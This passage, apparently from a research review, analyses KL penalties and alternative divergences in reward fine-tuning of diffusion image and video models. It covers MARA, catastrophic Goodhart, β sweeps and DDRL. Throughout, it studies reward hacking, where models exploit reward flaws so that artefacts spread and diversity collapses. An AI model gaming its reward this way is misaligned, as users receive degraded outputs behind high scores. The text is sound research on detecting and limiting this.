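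In their first case, the reference model makes two outputs equally often, but the outputs earn slightly different rewards. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely at the optimum. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* used this β for GenEval, although its penalty is not an exact endpoint KL. Group normalisation can make the effective coefficient smaller. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a nominal β of 0.01 in Flow-GRPO acts like 0.001 on the original reward scale. Real runs usually stop long before they reach the optimum, so their diversity may depend as much on stopping early as on β.

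In the second case, outputs have equal rewards, and their ratio stays exactly as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If photographs and drawings of a cat both get the maximum reward, and the reference model produces photographs 90% of the time and drawings 10%, the optimum keeps that split. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all high-reward outputs to have high probability, but keeping the split involves no drift from the reference model.

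When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which output is more common. In one of their simulations, the reference model preferred an output with reward 0.75 to one with reward 1, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two should be equally likely at

$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{-4.05+5.95}\approx0.132,$$

and the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Forward KL is often described as covering all the varieties in a distribution, while reverse KL settles on one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this contrast comes from fitting a restricted model, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with several peaks. A flexible model can match all the peaks with either divergence. What matters then is the target, and a forward KL penalty gives

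$$q_{\text{fwd}}(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)},$$

where Λ is a constant above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As β falls, Λ approaches the maximum, the denominator for the best outputs approaches zero, and they take nearly all the probability. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio.

### Rescaling rewards to keep variety

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all outputs above a chosen threshold. It picks one of these outputs as the anchor $z$, usually the one most likely under the reference model, and gives every other output $y$ above the threshold the reward

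$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\ln p_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The added term cancels the reference model's preference for $z$ over $y$, so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. In the cat example with β = 0.1, if photographs keep a reward of 1, drawings get $1+0.1\ln 9=1.22$, and the optimum changes from a 90/10 split to an even one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and on models that design molecules, but not on image models. In the simplest test, a language model earned a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularised runs settled on one of the two answers, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. In a creative-writing test, MARA with a forward KL penalty raised the average number of distinct answers from 4.01 for the starting model to 4.62, but a measure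 of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. In the molecule tests, MARA produced somewhat more high-scoring molecules without clearly increasing their structural variety.

Most of the collapsed runs in the first test chose "1", which the reference model already favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the reference ratio between the two answers, so the objective alone does not explain why some runs chose "2". Training can also create a preference. According to Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the update for each outcome is proportional to its current probability, so an outcome that is slightly ahead gets a larger update and moves further ahead. They say KL regularisation opposes this feedback but does not remove its cause. Their fix, which they tested on a grid problem, language models and molecule design,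 divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group. Image models almost never produce exactly the same image twice, so applying the fix to them would first require a way to sort images into categories.

MARA is hard to apply to images because it needs the reference model's probability of each finished image, which is impractical to compute. It would also make flaws in the reward more harmful. The reference model's low probability for a rare artefact normally holds that artefact back, but MARA removes this restraint for every image above the threshold. An artefact above the threshold would become as likely as any good image above it.

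A less drastic target keeps only the images that meet a minimum reward, in the same proportions as in the reference model. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, prove that this distribution has the smallest KL from the reference model of all those whose images all meet the minimum. If 10% of reference images met the minimum, including the 0.1% with the artefact, images with the artefact would make up 1% of the output, however far their rewards exceeded the minimum. Exponential reweighting, by contrast, keeps some images below the minimum and gives extra weight to those far above it. Zhai and colleagues approximate their target during generation, without fine-tuning the model.

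### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The artefact's reward was at most 1. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider rewards that are occasionally enormous. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

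Their theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, some model has an expected proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct such a model, choose a high threshold $t$ and increase the total probability of rewards above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these outputs earns more than $t$, so the average rises by about $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the reference model's probability of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

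$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} .$$

As $t$ grows, the first factor shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the product goes to zero.

For example, let $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=1$. Shifting the model so that one output in 1,000 has a reward above 1,000 raises the average by at least about 1 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With the light tail $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the same change requires about 0.99 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the constant $Z$ in the reweighted optimum is infinite, so the KL-regularised objective has no maximum for any β.

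If the true value is light-tailed, its average under the fine-tuned model must approach its average under the reference model as the KL approaches zero. The fine-tuned model can then have a huge proxy reward and no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not find one.

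They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal model's expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is correct on average at every level of true value, but large errors occur only for outputs of middling value, so selecting for very high scores mostly finds middling outputs with large errors.

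Their experiments used language reward models, one of which gave 16,000 generated texts scores that looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) likewise found that the top 20% of scores from a newer language reward model closely fitted a normal curve.

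There seems to be no comparable published test for image rewards. The theorem doesn't apply to GenEval or the OCR reward, which cannot exceed 1, or to PickScore and HPSv2, which are bounded because they are scaled cosine similarities. ImageReward has no built-in limit, but *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives an indirect hint about its tail. When the system kept whichever candidate ImageReward scored highest, the average best score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch, then stayed almost flat for the rest of a 300-second search. A heavy-tailed reward would probably have kept producing higher scores, although a short search cannot rule out very rare ones. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks less relevant to current image rewards than the artefact example, which occurred with a bounded reward.

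### Replacing the KL divergence

Developers can also change the shape of the optimum by penalising a different divergence. The f-divergences are a family that includes both directions of KL:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, apply this family to preference optimisation, which trains an image model on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. If $w$ is the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies an image's probability, they show that the optimum satisfies

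$$r=\beta f'(w)+\text{constant}.$$

The derivative $f'(w)$ acts as the price of making an image slightly more common. For reverse KL the price is $\ln w+1$, which keeps rising as $w$ grows. For forward KL it is $-1/w$, which levels off at 0. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, it is $\ln\frac{2w}{1+w}$, which levels off at $\ln 2$. Solving for the optimum in the artefact example gives these shares of artefacts:

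| Divergence | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| Forward KL | 3% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 42% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |

How strict a given β is depends on the divergence. Jensen–Shannon in this form penalises small changes half as much as the other two, but even with β doubled to 0.4 to compensate, it would allow 91% artefacts, compared with 13% for reverse KL at β = 0.2. Its penalty levels off, so it gives little protection against images that start out very rare. Forward KL preserves more ordinary images than reverse KL when β is low. At β = 0.05 it leaves about 5% of them, while reverse KL leaves about two in a million. The forward KL penalty here is relative to the reference model, and using forward KL to anchor to real data is a separate proposal.

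Sun and colleagues compared the divergences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 prompts and recommend Jensen–Shannon, which had the highest average on all four of their preference measures. Its advantages over reverse KL were small. Its average ImageReward was 0.631 against 0.619, and each average had a standard error of about 0.05. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, argue for reverse KL and report the best PickScore in every comparison. However, they use reverse KL to fit the model to its target, which is a separate choice from the divergence that shapes the target.

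The choice of divergence also had little effect on diversity in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The average CLIP similarity between images, which is higher when images are more alike, was 0.805 for the original model. After fine-tuning, it was between 0.837 and 0.845 for every divergence they tried, with the same value for Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL.

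## How much does a well-tuned KL penalty achieve?

A well-tuned KL penalty can stop a model from ignoring its prompts and can greatly reduce drift at a given reward. But in the most careful tests so far, the fine-tuned models were still clearly less diverse than the reference model. The best coefficient varies across rewards and models, and developers have to train several times to find it.

### Early results in favour of the penalty

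In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the penalty by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD1.4) on the LAION aesthetic predictor, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The predictor rates how attractive an image is but does not take the prompt as input, so a model can score well by making the same kind of picture for every prompt.

Their method builds the penalty into the training target. For two images $a$ and $b$ generated from the same prompt, let $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ be the logarithms of the factors by which fine-tuning has multiplied the probabilities of their denoising trajectories. The best model under a path KL penalty satisfies

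$$\rho_a-\rho_b=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta},$$

and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides.

With β = 0.1, the model generated similar images for all the animals. As β increased, so did the images' scores on HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account and were not part of the training reward. With β = 10, the images matched their prompts and still had a much higher aesthetic score than the original model's. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, also produced images that did not match their prompts, but it is a different algorithm, so comparing the two values of β gives better evidence that the penalty made the difference.

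The penalty helps here because it compares the fine-tuned and reference models on the same prompt. The aesthetic predictor gives a beautiful landscape a high score even when the prompt is "cat", but the reference model would almost never generate a landscape for that prompt, so the penalty is large.

Liu and colleagues reported similar benefits when they trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, while four automatic measures of image quality did not get noticeably worse on DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts. They chose β so that the KL stayed small and nearly constant during training. They write that, with a suitable β, the model kept its image quality and reached the same high reward as without a penalty, but took longer to do so. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. When they trained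 on PickScore without a penalty, image quality did not decline, but the images lost their variety.

Those four quality measures cannot detect a loss of diversity. Passaro and colleagues measured the diversity of the GenEval model that Liu and colleagues had released, presumably the version trained with the penalty. Its DreamSim diversity was 0.155 on GenEval prompts, about half the original model's 0.302, and 0.189 on DrawBench prompts, down from 0.274. Its average ImageReward was higher than the original model's on both sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues' claim that very little reward hacking occurred therefore seems right for the quality of individual images, but not for their variety.

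### Why compare models at the same reward?

A stronger penalty usually slows training, so after a fixed number of steps, a strongly penalised model tends to have a lower reward and be closer to the reference model simply because it has learned less. Developers could get the same result in fewer steps by stopping a weakly penalised run early. Models must therefore be compared at the same reward to find out whether the penalty does more than slow training.

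Passaro and colleagues did this for SD3.5-M. They trained it with RAM, one of the fast methods that re-weight finished images, and varied only β, the coefficient of its velocity penalty. For each value of β, they did three training runs with different random seeds and the same compute budget. They measured the reward on the test prompts every 10 steps and kept each run's first checkpoint that reached the target. A value of β counted as successful only if all three runs reached the target.

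They then generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts and compared them with the reference model's images for the same prompts. The FID values below measure drift from the reference model, so lower is better. With only 64 images per prompt, sampling error can affect these values, so percentage changes in FID only roughly indicate changes in drift.

| Target reward | β | Runs that reached it | Average steps | FID | DreamSim diversity |
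|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, 0.96 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 67 | 219 | 0.128 |
| | 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – | – |
| | 4 | 3 of 3 | 123 | 138 | 0.185 |
| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 137 | 137 | 0.192 |
| | 6 | 2 of 3 | – | – | – |
| GenEval, 0.95 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 157 | 133 | 0.163 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 143 | 117 | 0.170 |
| | 3 | 3 of 3 | 187 | 113 | 0.184 |
| | 4 | not all | – | – | – |
| GenEval, 0.96 | 1 | 2 of 3 | – | – | – |
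| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 210 | 120 | 0.174 |
| | 3 | 1 of 3 | – | – | – |
| | 4 | none | – | – | – |

### Large gains on text rendering, small ones on GenEval

On the OCR reward, raising β from 2 to 4 cut the FID from 219 to 138 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.185. The original model's diversity on these prompts was 0.258, so the stronger penalty prevented almost half of the loss seen at β = 2. The drop in FID is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 24 at β = 2 and 7 at β = 4. All these models had reached the same reward, so the penalty must have done more than slow the training down. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping.

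Image quality was also higher with the stronger penalty. The average ImageReward on the OCR prompts was 1.00 for the original model, 0.55 at β = 2 and 1.06 at β = 4. With the weak penalty, the model learned to write more accurately, but its pictures got worse by this measure.

Raising β from 4 to 5 made little further difference. All the runs at those two values reached the target of 0.96, but one run at β = 3 and one of the three at β = 6 missed it. Too strong a penalty can't explain the miss at β = 3, so chance probably plays a part in which runs just reach the target. Clearer evidence that a strong penalty limits the reward comes from single runs at β = 8 and β = 12, where the OCR reward peaked at 0.950 and 0.923.

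The gains on GenEval were smaller. At a reward of 0.95, going from β = 1 to β = 3 reduced the FID from 133 to 113 and raised diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, avoiding only about 15% of the loss of diversity. Much of the improvement in FID came between β = 1 and β = 2, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the runs at β = 1 varied so much. On DrawBench prompts, the FID was nearly the same at β = 2 and β = 3.

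The penalty may have had less to correct on GenEval prompts. Average ImageReward on these prompts rose even at β = 1, so a stronger penalty had no fall in measured quality to prevent. Some of the drift was also needed to correct wrong counts, colours and positions.

These sweeps did not include a run without a penalty, so they may understate the penalty's total benefit. Passaro and colleagues also trained SD3.5-M with AWM and DiffusionNFT, two related methods whose default versions have little or no penalty relative to the original model. At GenEval rewards of 0.95 and 0.96, the resulting models had diversity of 0.095 and 0.109, well below every RAM model in the table. This is consistent with even a weak penalty helping, but each result comes from a single run and the methods differ in other ways.

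### Training can fail if the penalty is too strong

A cautious developer might set β high and accept a lower reward, but this can make training unstable. With β = 4 on GenEval, the reward of every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, and at least one run collapsed. The cause must lie in the training process, because the best model under the objective approaches the reference model as β grows.

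The update rule suggests one possible cause. For each noisy image, Passaro and colleagues train the network's velocity towards the target

$$v_\theta+\beta\,(v_{\text{ref}}-v_\theta)+100\,A\,(v_{\text{data}}-v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $A$ is the normalised reward of the finished image, $v_{\text{data}}$ is the true velocity on the line between that image and the added noise, and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the network. Without the reward term, the target at β = 1 is exactly the reference model's prediction. At β = 4 it lies beyond that prediction, by three times the current gap between the two networks. A small training step in this direction still brings the network closer to the reference model, but a large one can overshoot. The learning rate was the same for every β, so overshooting is plausible, though Passaro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

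The factor of 100 also helps explain why their coefficients look so large. A β of 3 with a reward multiplied by 100 has the same relative weight as a β of 0.03 with the normalised reward.

A very weak penalty made training less stable. On GenEval, drift varied 3 to 10 times as much between seeds at β = 1 as at β = 2 or β = 3, and the reward in the β = 1 runs sometimes dropped by up to 0.037 before recovering. A single OCR run at β = 1 collapsed after reaching its peak.

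### A coefficient rarely transfers

The useful range of β was narrow and differed between the two tasks, even with the same model and training code. A β of 4 worked well for the OCR reward but made training fail on GenEval. The best value also depended on the target reward. On GenEval, β = 3 gave the least drift at a target of 0.95, but only one of its three runs reached 0.96.

The best coefficient can differ much more between models. Jena and colleagues trained SD1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with DRaFT, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. They penalised the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and reference models, testing eight coefficients β from 0.1 to 50. Judging by sample images, SD1.4 did best at β = 0.1 and broke down at values where SDXL worked well, such as β = 10. Smaller coefficients did not improve SDXL's image quality.

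Image size does not explain this hundredfold difference. SDXL's images had four times as many pixels, so a penalty summed over the whole image would be larger for SDXL and need a lower coefficient, the opposite of what Jena and colleagues found. Their penalty was also incomplete, because they computed gradients only through the last denoising step to get stable training and high rewards. The exact values may therefore not apply to other implementations.

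The reward also matters. Deng and colleagues used β = 10 to keep images faithful to their prompts under the aesthetic reward, more than 300,000 times the β = 0.00003 they used for HPSv2 and PickScore in experiments of similar size. The rewards' different scales probably explain only a small part of this gap, since Deng and colleagues gave PickScore just 200 times the weight of the aesthetic score when they combined the rewards. More likely, the aesthetic reward needed a far stronger penalty because it ignores the prompt.

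Even knowing the formula for the penalty is not enough to interpret a published coefficient. Deng and colleagues' code averages the log-ratios over the 50 denoising steps, but their formula sums them. This difference alone makes β = 10 in the code equivalent to β = 0.2 in the formula.

### The cost of finding it

Because β is part of the training objective, every value requires a new training run. Each of Jena and colleagues' runs took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU hours. Testing eight coefficients on two models with two rewards takes 32 runs, or about 1,000 GPU hours. Passaro and colleagues allotted 288 GPU hours to each GenEval run and 144 to each OCR run, or about 5,600 GPU hours for the 27 runs in their main sweeps. A single run per β would have used less compute but been less reliable, because runs with the same β often differed in whether they could reach a target.

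LoRA scaling avoids the repeated training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and stores the fine-tuning as a separate, compact change to them. After a single training run, a developer can multiply this change by any number between 0 and 1 to move the model part of the way back towards the reference.

Jena and colleagues show that LoRA scaling also amounts to a penalty, under some assumptions. Let $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta$ the fine-tuned ones, and suppose that the training loss near the fine-tuned weights is well approximated by a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix $H$. Adding the penalty

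$$\kappa\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

to this loss moves its minimum to

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta}{1+\kappa}.$$

For example, κ = 1 halves the change. This penalty acts on the weights, while the KL penalty acts on the network's predictions. The quadratic approximation may also be poor if the fine-tuned weights are far from the original ones.

For each setting, Jena and colleagues plotted the reward against several measures of how well the images covered the reference model's variety, using 50 images for each of 40 prompts. The KL penalty seemed to give a better trade-off than LoRA scaling for models trained on HPSv2, but LoRA scaling tended to do better for models trained on PickScore. The KL penalty therefore did not reliably beat LoRA scaling, even though it needs more runs and LoRA scaling needs only one. Jena and colleagues' own method,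 which mixes the two models' predictions during generation, outperformed both in most of their comparisons.

### Diversity at the best settings

Even with the best β for each target, fine-tuning still reduced diversity substantially. At a GenEval reward of 0.95, the model with β = 3 kept 61% of the original DreamSim diversity on GenEval prompts and 78% on DrawBench. At an OCR reward of 0.96, the model with β = 5 kept 74% on OCR prompts and 92% on DrawBench. The loss was larger on prompts like those in the training set, where the reward had the most direct effect.

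Not all of this loss is harmful. If a prompt asks for four clocks and the original model sometimes draws two and sometimes three, those mistakes add to its measured diversity. Fine-tuning that only corrected them would also reduce that diversity.

But some of the loss is avoidable. When Passaro and colleagues kept RAM's penalty and added a reward that depends on the whole set of generated images, diversity rose further at the same task reward. They developed the added reward, so they had an interest in showing the limits of the penalty alone, but they tuned β for the baseline and gave every run the same compute budget. Tuning β reduced the damage at a given reward, especially on text rendering, but it did not produce the most diverse model that could earn that reward.

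## Why can images get worse while the measured KL stays flat?

A fine-tuned model can keep changing while its measured KL from the reference model stays flat, and it can drift towards kinds of images for which the reference model is a poor guide. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blame this unreliable guidance for over-optimisation. They replace the KL penalty with ordinary diffusion training on a fixed set of images or videos.

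### Noise textures at a stable KL

Ye and colleagues worked mainly with Cosmos2.5, an NVIDIA model that generates videos of physically plausible scenes. It denoises a whole clip much as an image model denoises a picture, so the same KL penalty applies. In one test they raised β to 0.1, ten times the value they used for Flow-GRPO in their main comparison. The measured KL levelled off around the middle of training, but after longer training the videos showed unrealistic noise textures.

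With lower KL coefficients (β from 0.001 to 0.1), Flow-GRPO's videos were still worse than the original model's after 256 training iterations. DanceGRPO, a similar method without a KL penalty, also made the videos worse. Its videos had exaggerated colours and styles, while Flow-GRPO's were blurry and jittery. In blind comparisons, people preferred the original model's videos to those from either method, although the fine-tuned models had higher rewards.

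A flat KL curve alone does not show that a model has stayed close to its reference, though developers can easily take it as a sign of safety. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) reports a low, stable KL while fine-tuning a video model and concludes that the penalty prevented large shifts. A low path KL would support that conclusion if the code weighted the denoising steps correctly.

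### How the reference model can become a poor guide

The usual penalty compares the fine-tuned and reference networks' predictions on noisy images that the fine-tuned model generates. The reference network learned to denoise pictures from its training data with noise added. Reward training can lead the fine-tuned model to generate noisy images that rarely or never occurred in the reference network's training. The reference network's predictions for these images may be poor, so the fine-tuned model can match them, keeping the penalty low, and still produce a bad image. Ye and colleagues add that small differences between the networks at each step can accumulate into a large shift.

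For example, suppose the reference model reaches a certain unusual noisy image in one of every 1,000 trajectories, and its predictions from there lead to noise textures. A fine-tuned model that always reaches that image accumulates a KL of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats on the way. If it then copies the reference network exactly, the remaining steps add nothing to the KL, but the finished image still has noise textures. A perfectly trained reference network would have turned the same noisy image into a plausible picture.

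Here too, a rare artefact becomes common. It comes from flaws in the reference model that almost never appear in that model's own output, because it seldom reaches the noisy images that expose them.

A small, correctly weighted path KL rules out a large accumulated shift, however badly the reference model was trained. The diagnosis of accumulated shift can therefore be right only if the KL levelled off at a value too high to rule out such a shift, or if the code underestimated the KL. A high value is quite possible for video, because a clip has far more latent coordinates than an image and small changes to each add up.

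### What the flat curve leaves open

In the β = 0.1 test, the videos had artefacts despite a strong penalty and a stable KL. This doesn't show that poor predictions by the reference network caused the artefacts. Establishing that would require measuring the network's errors on the noisy videos that the fine-tuned model passes through, and Ye and colleagues report no such measurement.

Another possible explanation is that the model kept changing at a constant KL. In the earlier cat example, the reference model made photographs and drawings equally often. A model that makes 90% photographs and one that makes 90% drawings both have a KL of 0.37 nats from the reference. With many kinds of images, a model can move gradually from one mixture to a very different one without changing its KL. Later training could then replace useful changes with harmful ones while the KL curve stays flat.

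The direction of a change may also matter more than its size. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, using the text-to-image model Z-Image after 360 steps of training on GenEval. They used classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes images clearer and more faithful to the prompt by exaggerating the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

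Zheng and colleagues took the change that fine-tuning had made to the predicted velocity at every denoising step and rotated it to a chosen angle from the guidance direction, keeping its length fixed. The original change was almost perpendicular to that direction, at about 93.5 degrees on average. Rotating it towards guidance made the images clearer and more faithful to their prompts but lowered the GenEval reward. Rotating it away from guidance quickly made the images worse, and generation often failed.

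At any given noisy image, the velocity penalty depends only on the size of the change in velocity, not its direction. Good and bad images can therefore have equal penalties, even if the reference network's predictions are reliable.

Their training method provides further evidence. It adds noise to the fine-tuned model's own predicted images, uses the frozen reference network to compute the guidance direction for those noised images, and pushes the fine-tuned model in that direction. This improved nearly all of their quality measures under four rewards. If the reference network were generally unreliable on the fine-tuned model's images, the method should not have worked so well, although the added noise may have made those images more familiar to the network.

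Ye and colleagues call on-policy regularisation "the primary cause of reward hacking in diffusion RL". Their experiments make it a plausible cause but don't rule out other causes.

### From forward KL to ordinary diffusion training

Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) evaluates the penalty on off-policy samples, which are images or videos that come from a dataset or that the reference model generated before training. Reward training cannot change these samples, so they stay in the region that the developers chose. A similar idea had already worked in robotics. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) compared forward and reverse KL for diffusion models that control simulated robots and found that forward KL did better.

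Replacing reverse KL with forward KL in the objective, the obvious way to do this, changes the optimum. Ye and colleagues want the reverse-KL optimum, which multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The forward-KL optimum, derived earlier, can also be narrow. According to a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), if the best option leads all others by at least 0.1 in reward and β = 0.001, the others together get at most 1% of the probability.

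DDRL gets the desired optimum by transforming the reward first. Leaving out the prompt, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\lambda(u(x))\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p),\qquad u(x)=\frac{r(x)-Z}{\beta},$$

where λ is an increasing function and $Z$ is a constant that serves as a baseline for the reward. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one image to another must not improve the objective, so the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ must be the same for every image:

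$$\lambda(u(x))+\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p(x)}=\mu .$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\mu-\lambda(u(x))}.$$

Ye and colleagues choose $\lambda(u)=-e^{-u}$. With μ = 0, the right-hand side becomes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{u(x)}$, and the probabilities sum to 1 if $Z=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only optimum:

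$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

If the data come from the reference model, this is the optimum of the usual KL-regularised objective. In the earlier artefact example, both objectives would then allow the same share of artefacts. The theorem therefore gives a better target only if the data are better than the reference model's output.

The second part of the derivation turns the forward KL into something that developers can compute. Take an image from the dataset and add noise to it step by step until nothing of it is left. Given the original image, the ideal way to undo each noising step is a Gaussian. The model's denoising step is a Gaussian with the same variance, so the KL between them depends only on the squared difference of their means. Adding up the steps gives

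$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\big]+\text{constant},$$

where ε is the noise that was added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it and $w_t$ is a fixed weight. Apart from the constant, this is the loss that diffusion models minimise in their initial training. The penalty therefore requires images but no reference network.

### The training procedure

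Each iteration of DDRL has four steps:

1. The code picks a prompt $c$ and a matching image or video from the dataset.
2. The current model generates a group of outputs for the prompt, eight in the video experiments. A scorer rates them, and the code converts each reward $r$ to an advantage, $A=(r-\text{mean})/(\beta\cdot\text{std})$, using the group's mean and standard deviation.
3. At half of the 20 denoising steps, the code computes two terms. One is the ordinary diffusion loss on the dataset example, with noise added to match the step. The other is the policy-gradient term $-A\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ for the generated output.
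4. The code updates the network to reduce the sum of the two terms.

DDRL saves memory because it doesn't keep a copy of the reference network. Computing the diffusion loss at every trained step doubles the number of network evaluations, so Ye and colleagues also tried computing it once per generated video, at a random noise level. They describe this version as equally effective. After 256 iterations, its reward was slightly higher than the every-step version's for videos generated from text (0.636 against 0.627) but clearly lower for videos generated from a starting image (0.143 against 0.180).

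### The working version leaves out the transformation

The advantage in step 2 contains no λ because Ye and colleagues dropped it to keep reward scales comparable with those of other methods. They might have had to drop it anyway for numerical reasons. At β = 0.01, a reward equal to $Z$ has a transformed value of −1, and a reward 0.1 lower has a value of about −22,000. Ye and colleagues also dropped the weights $w_t$ for stability and replaced $Z$ with the group's mean reward.

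Without λ, the objective is essentially the plain forward KL objective, which was rejected because of its optimum. In the artefact example with β = 0.2, that optimum contains 80% artefacts instead of 13%.

It can even contain artefacts that never occur in the data. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that forward KL adds no penalty for particular outputs to which the reference distribution gives zero probability. If such outputs have a higher reward than everything the reference distribution contains, the optimum may include them. Suppose every image in the dataset has a reward of 0.5, and some artefact absent from the dataset has a reward of 1. If a share $s$ of the model's output follows the dataset and the rest has the artefact, the part of the objective that depends on $s$ is

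$$0.5\,s+(1-s)+\beta\ln s .$$

This is highest at $s=2\beta$, so with β = 0.1 the best model produces 80% artefacts. With the transformation, it would produce none, because λ limits how much a high reward can add to the objective.

In 2023, Fan and colleagues preferred on-policy samples for the related reason that a penalty on a fixed dataset covers only the images in it. Suppose 10% of a model's output turns into an artefact that the reference model generates once in a million images. The reverse KL is then about 1.06 nats, while the forward KL is only 0.11 and would hardly change if the artefact were even rarer. Forward KL mainly penalises a model for losing images that it should still be able to generate.

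These calculations assume that the probability of each image can be adjusted freely. A real network uses the same weights for all images, so training on realistic images probably also improves its predictions for others. This would help explain why DDRL can work without the transformation, but the theorem doesn't cover this effect. DDRL's results therefore support combining reward training with ordinary diffusion training, but provide little evidence about the objective in the theorem.

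### The video experiments

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, using about a million GPU hours in total. One reward, VideoAlign, averaged scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. The other averaged five VBench scores, including those for smooth motion and a consistent background. As its dataset, DDRL used the high-quality videos on which developers had fine-tuned the model before reward training.

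Fifteen researchers compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced them, and made about 9,600 comparisons in total. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that DDRL won minus the percentage it lost.

| Reward and task | Original, 2B | DanceGRPO, 2B | Flow-GRPO, 2B | Original, 14B | DanceGRPO, 14B | Flow-GRPO, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign, from text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
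| VideoAlign, from an image | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| VBench, from text | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| VBench, from an image | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

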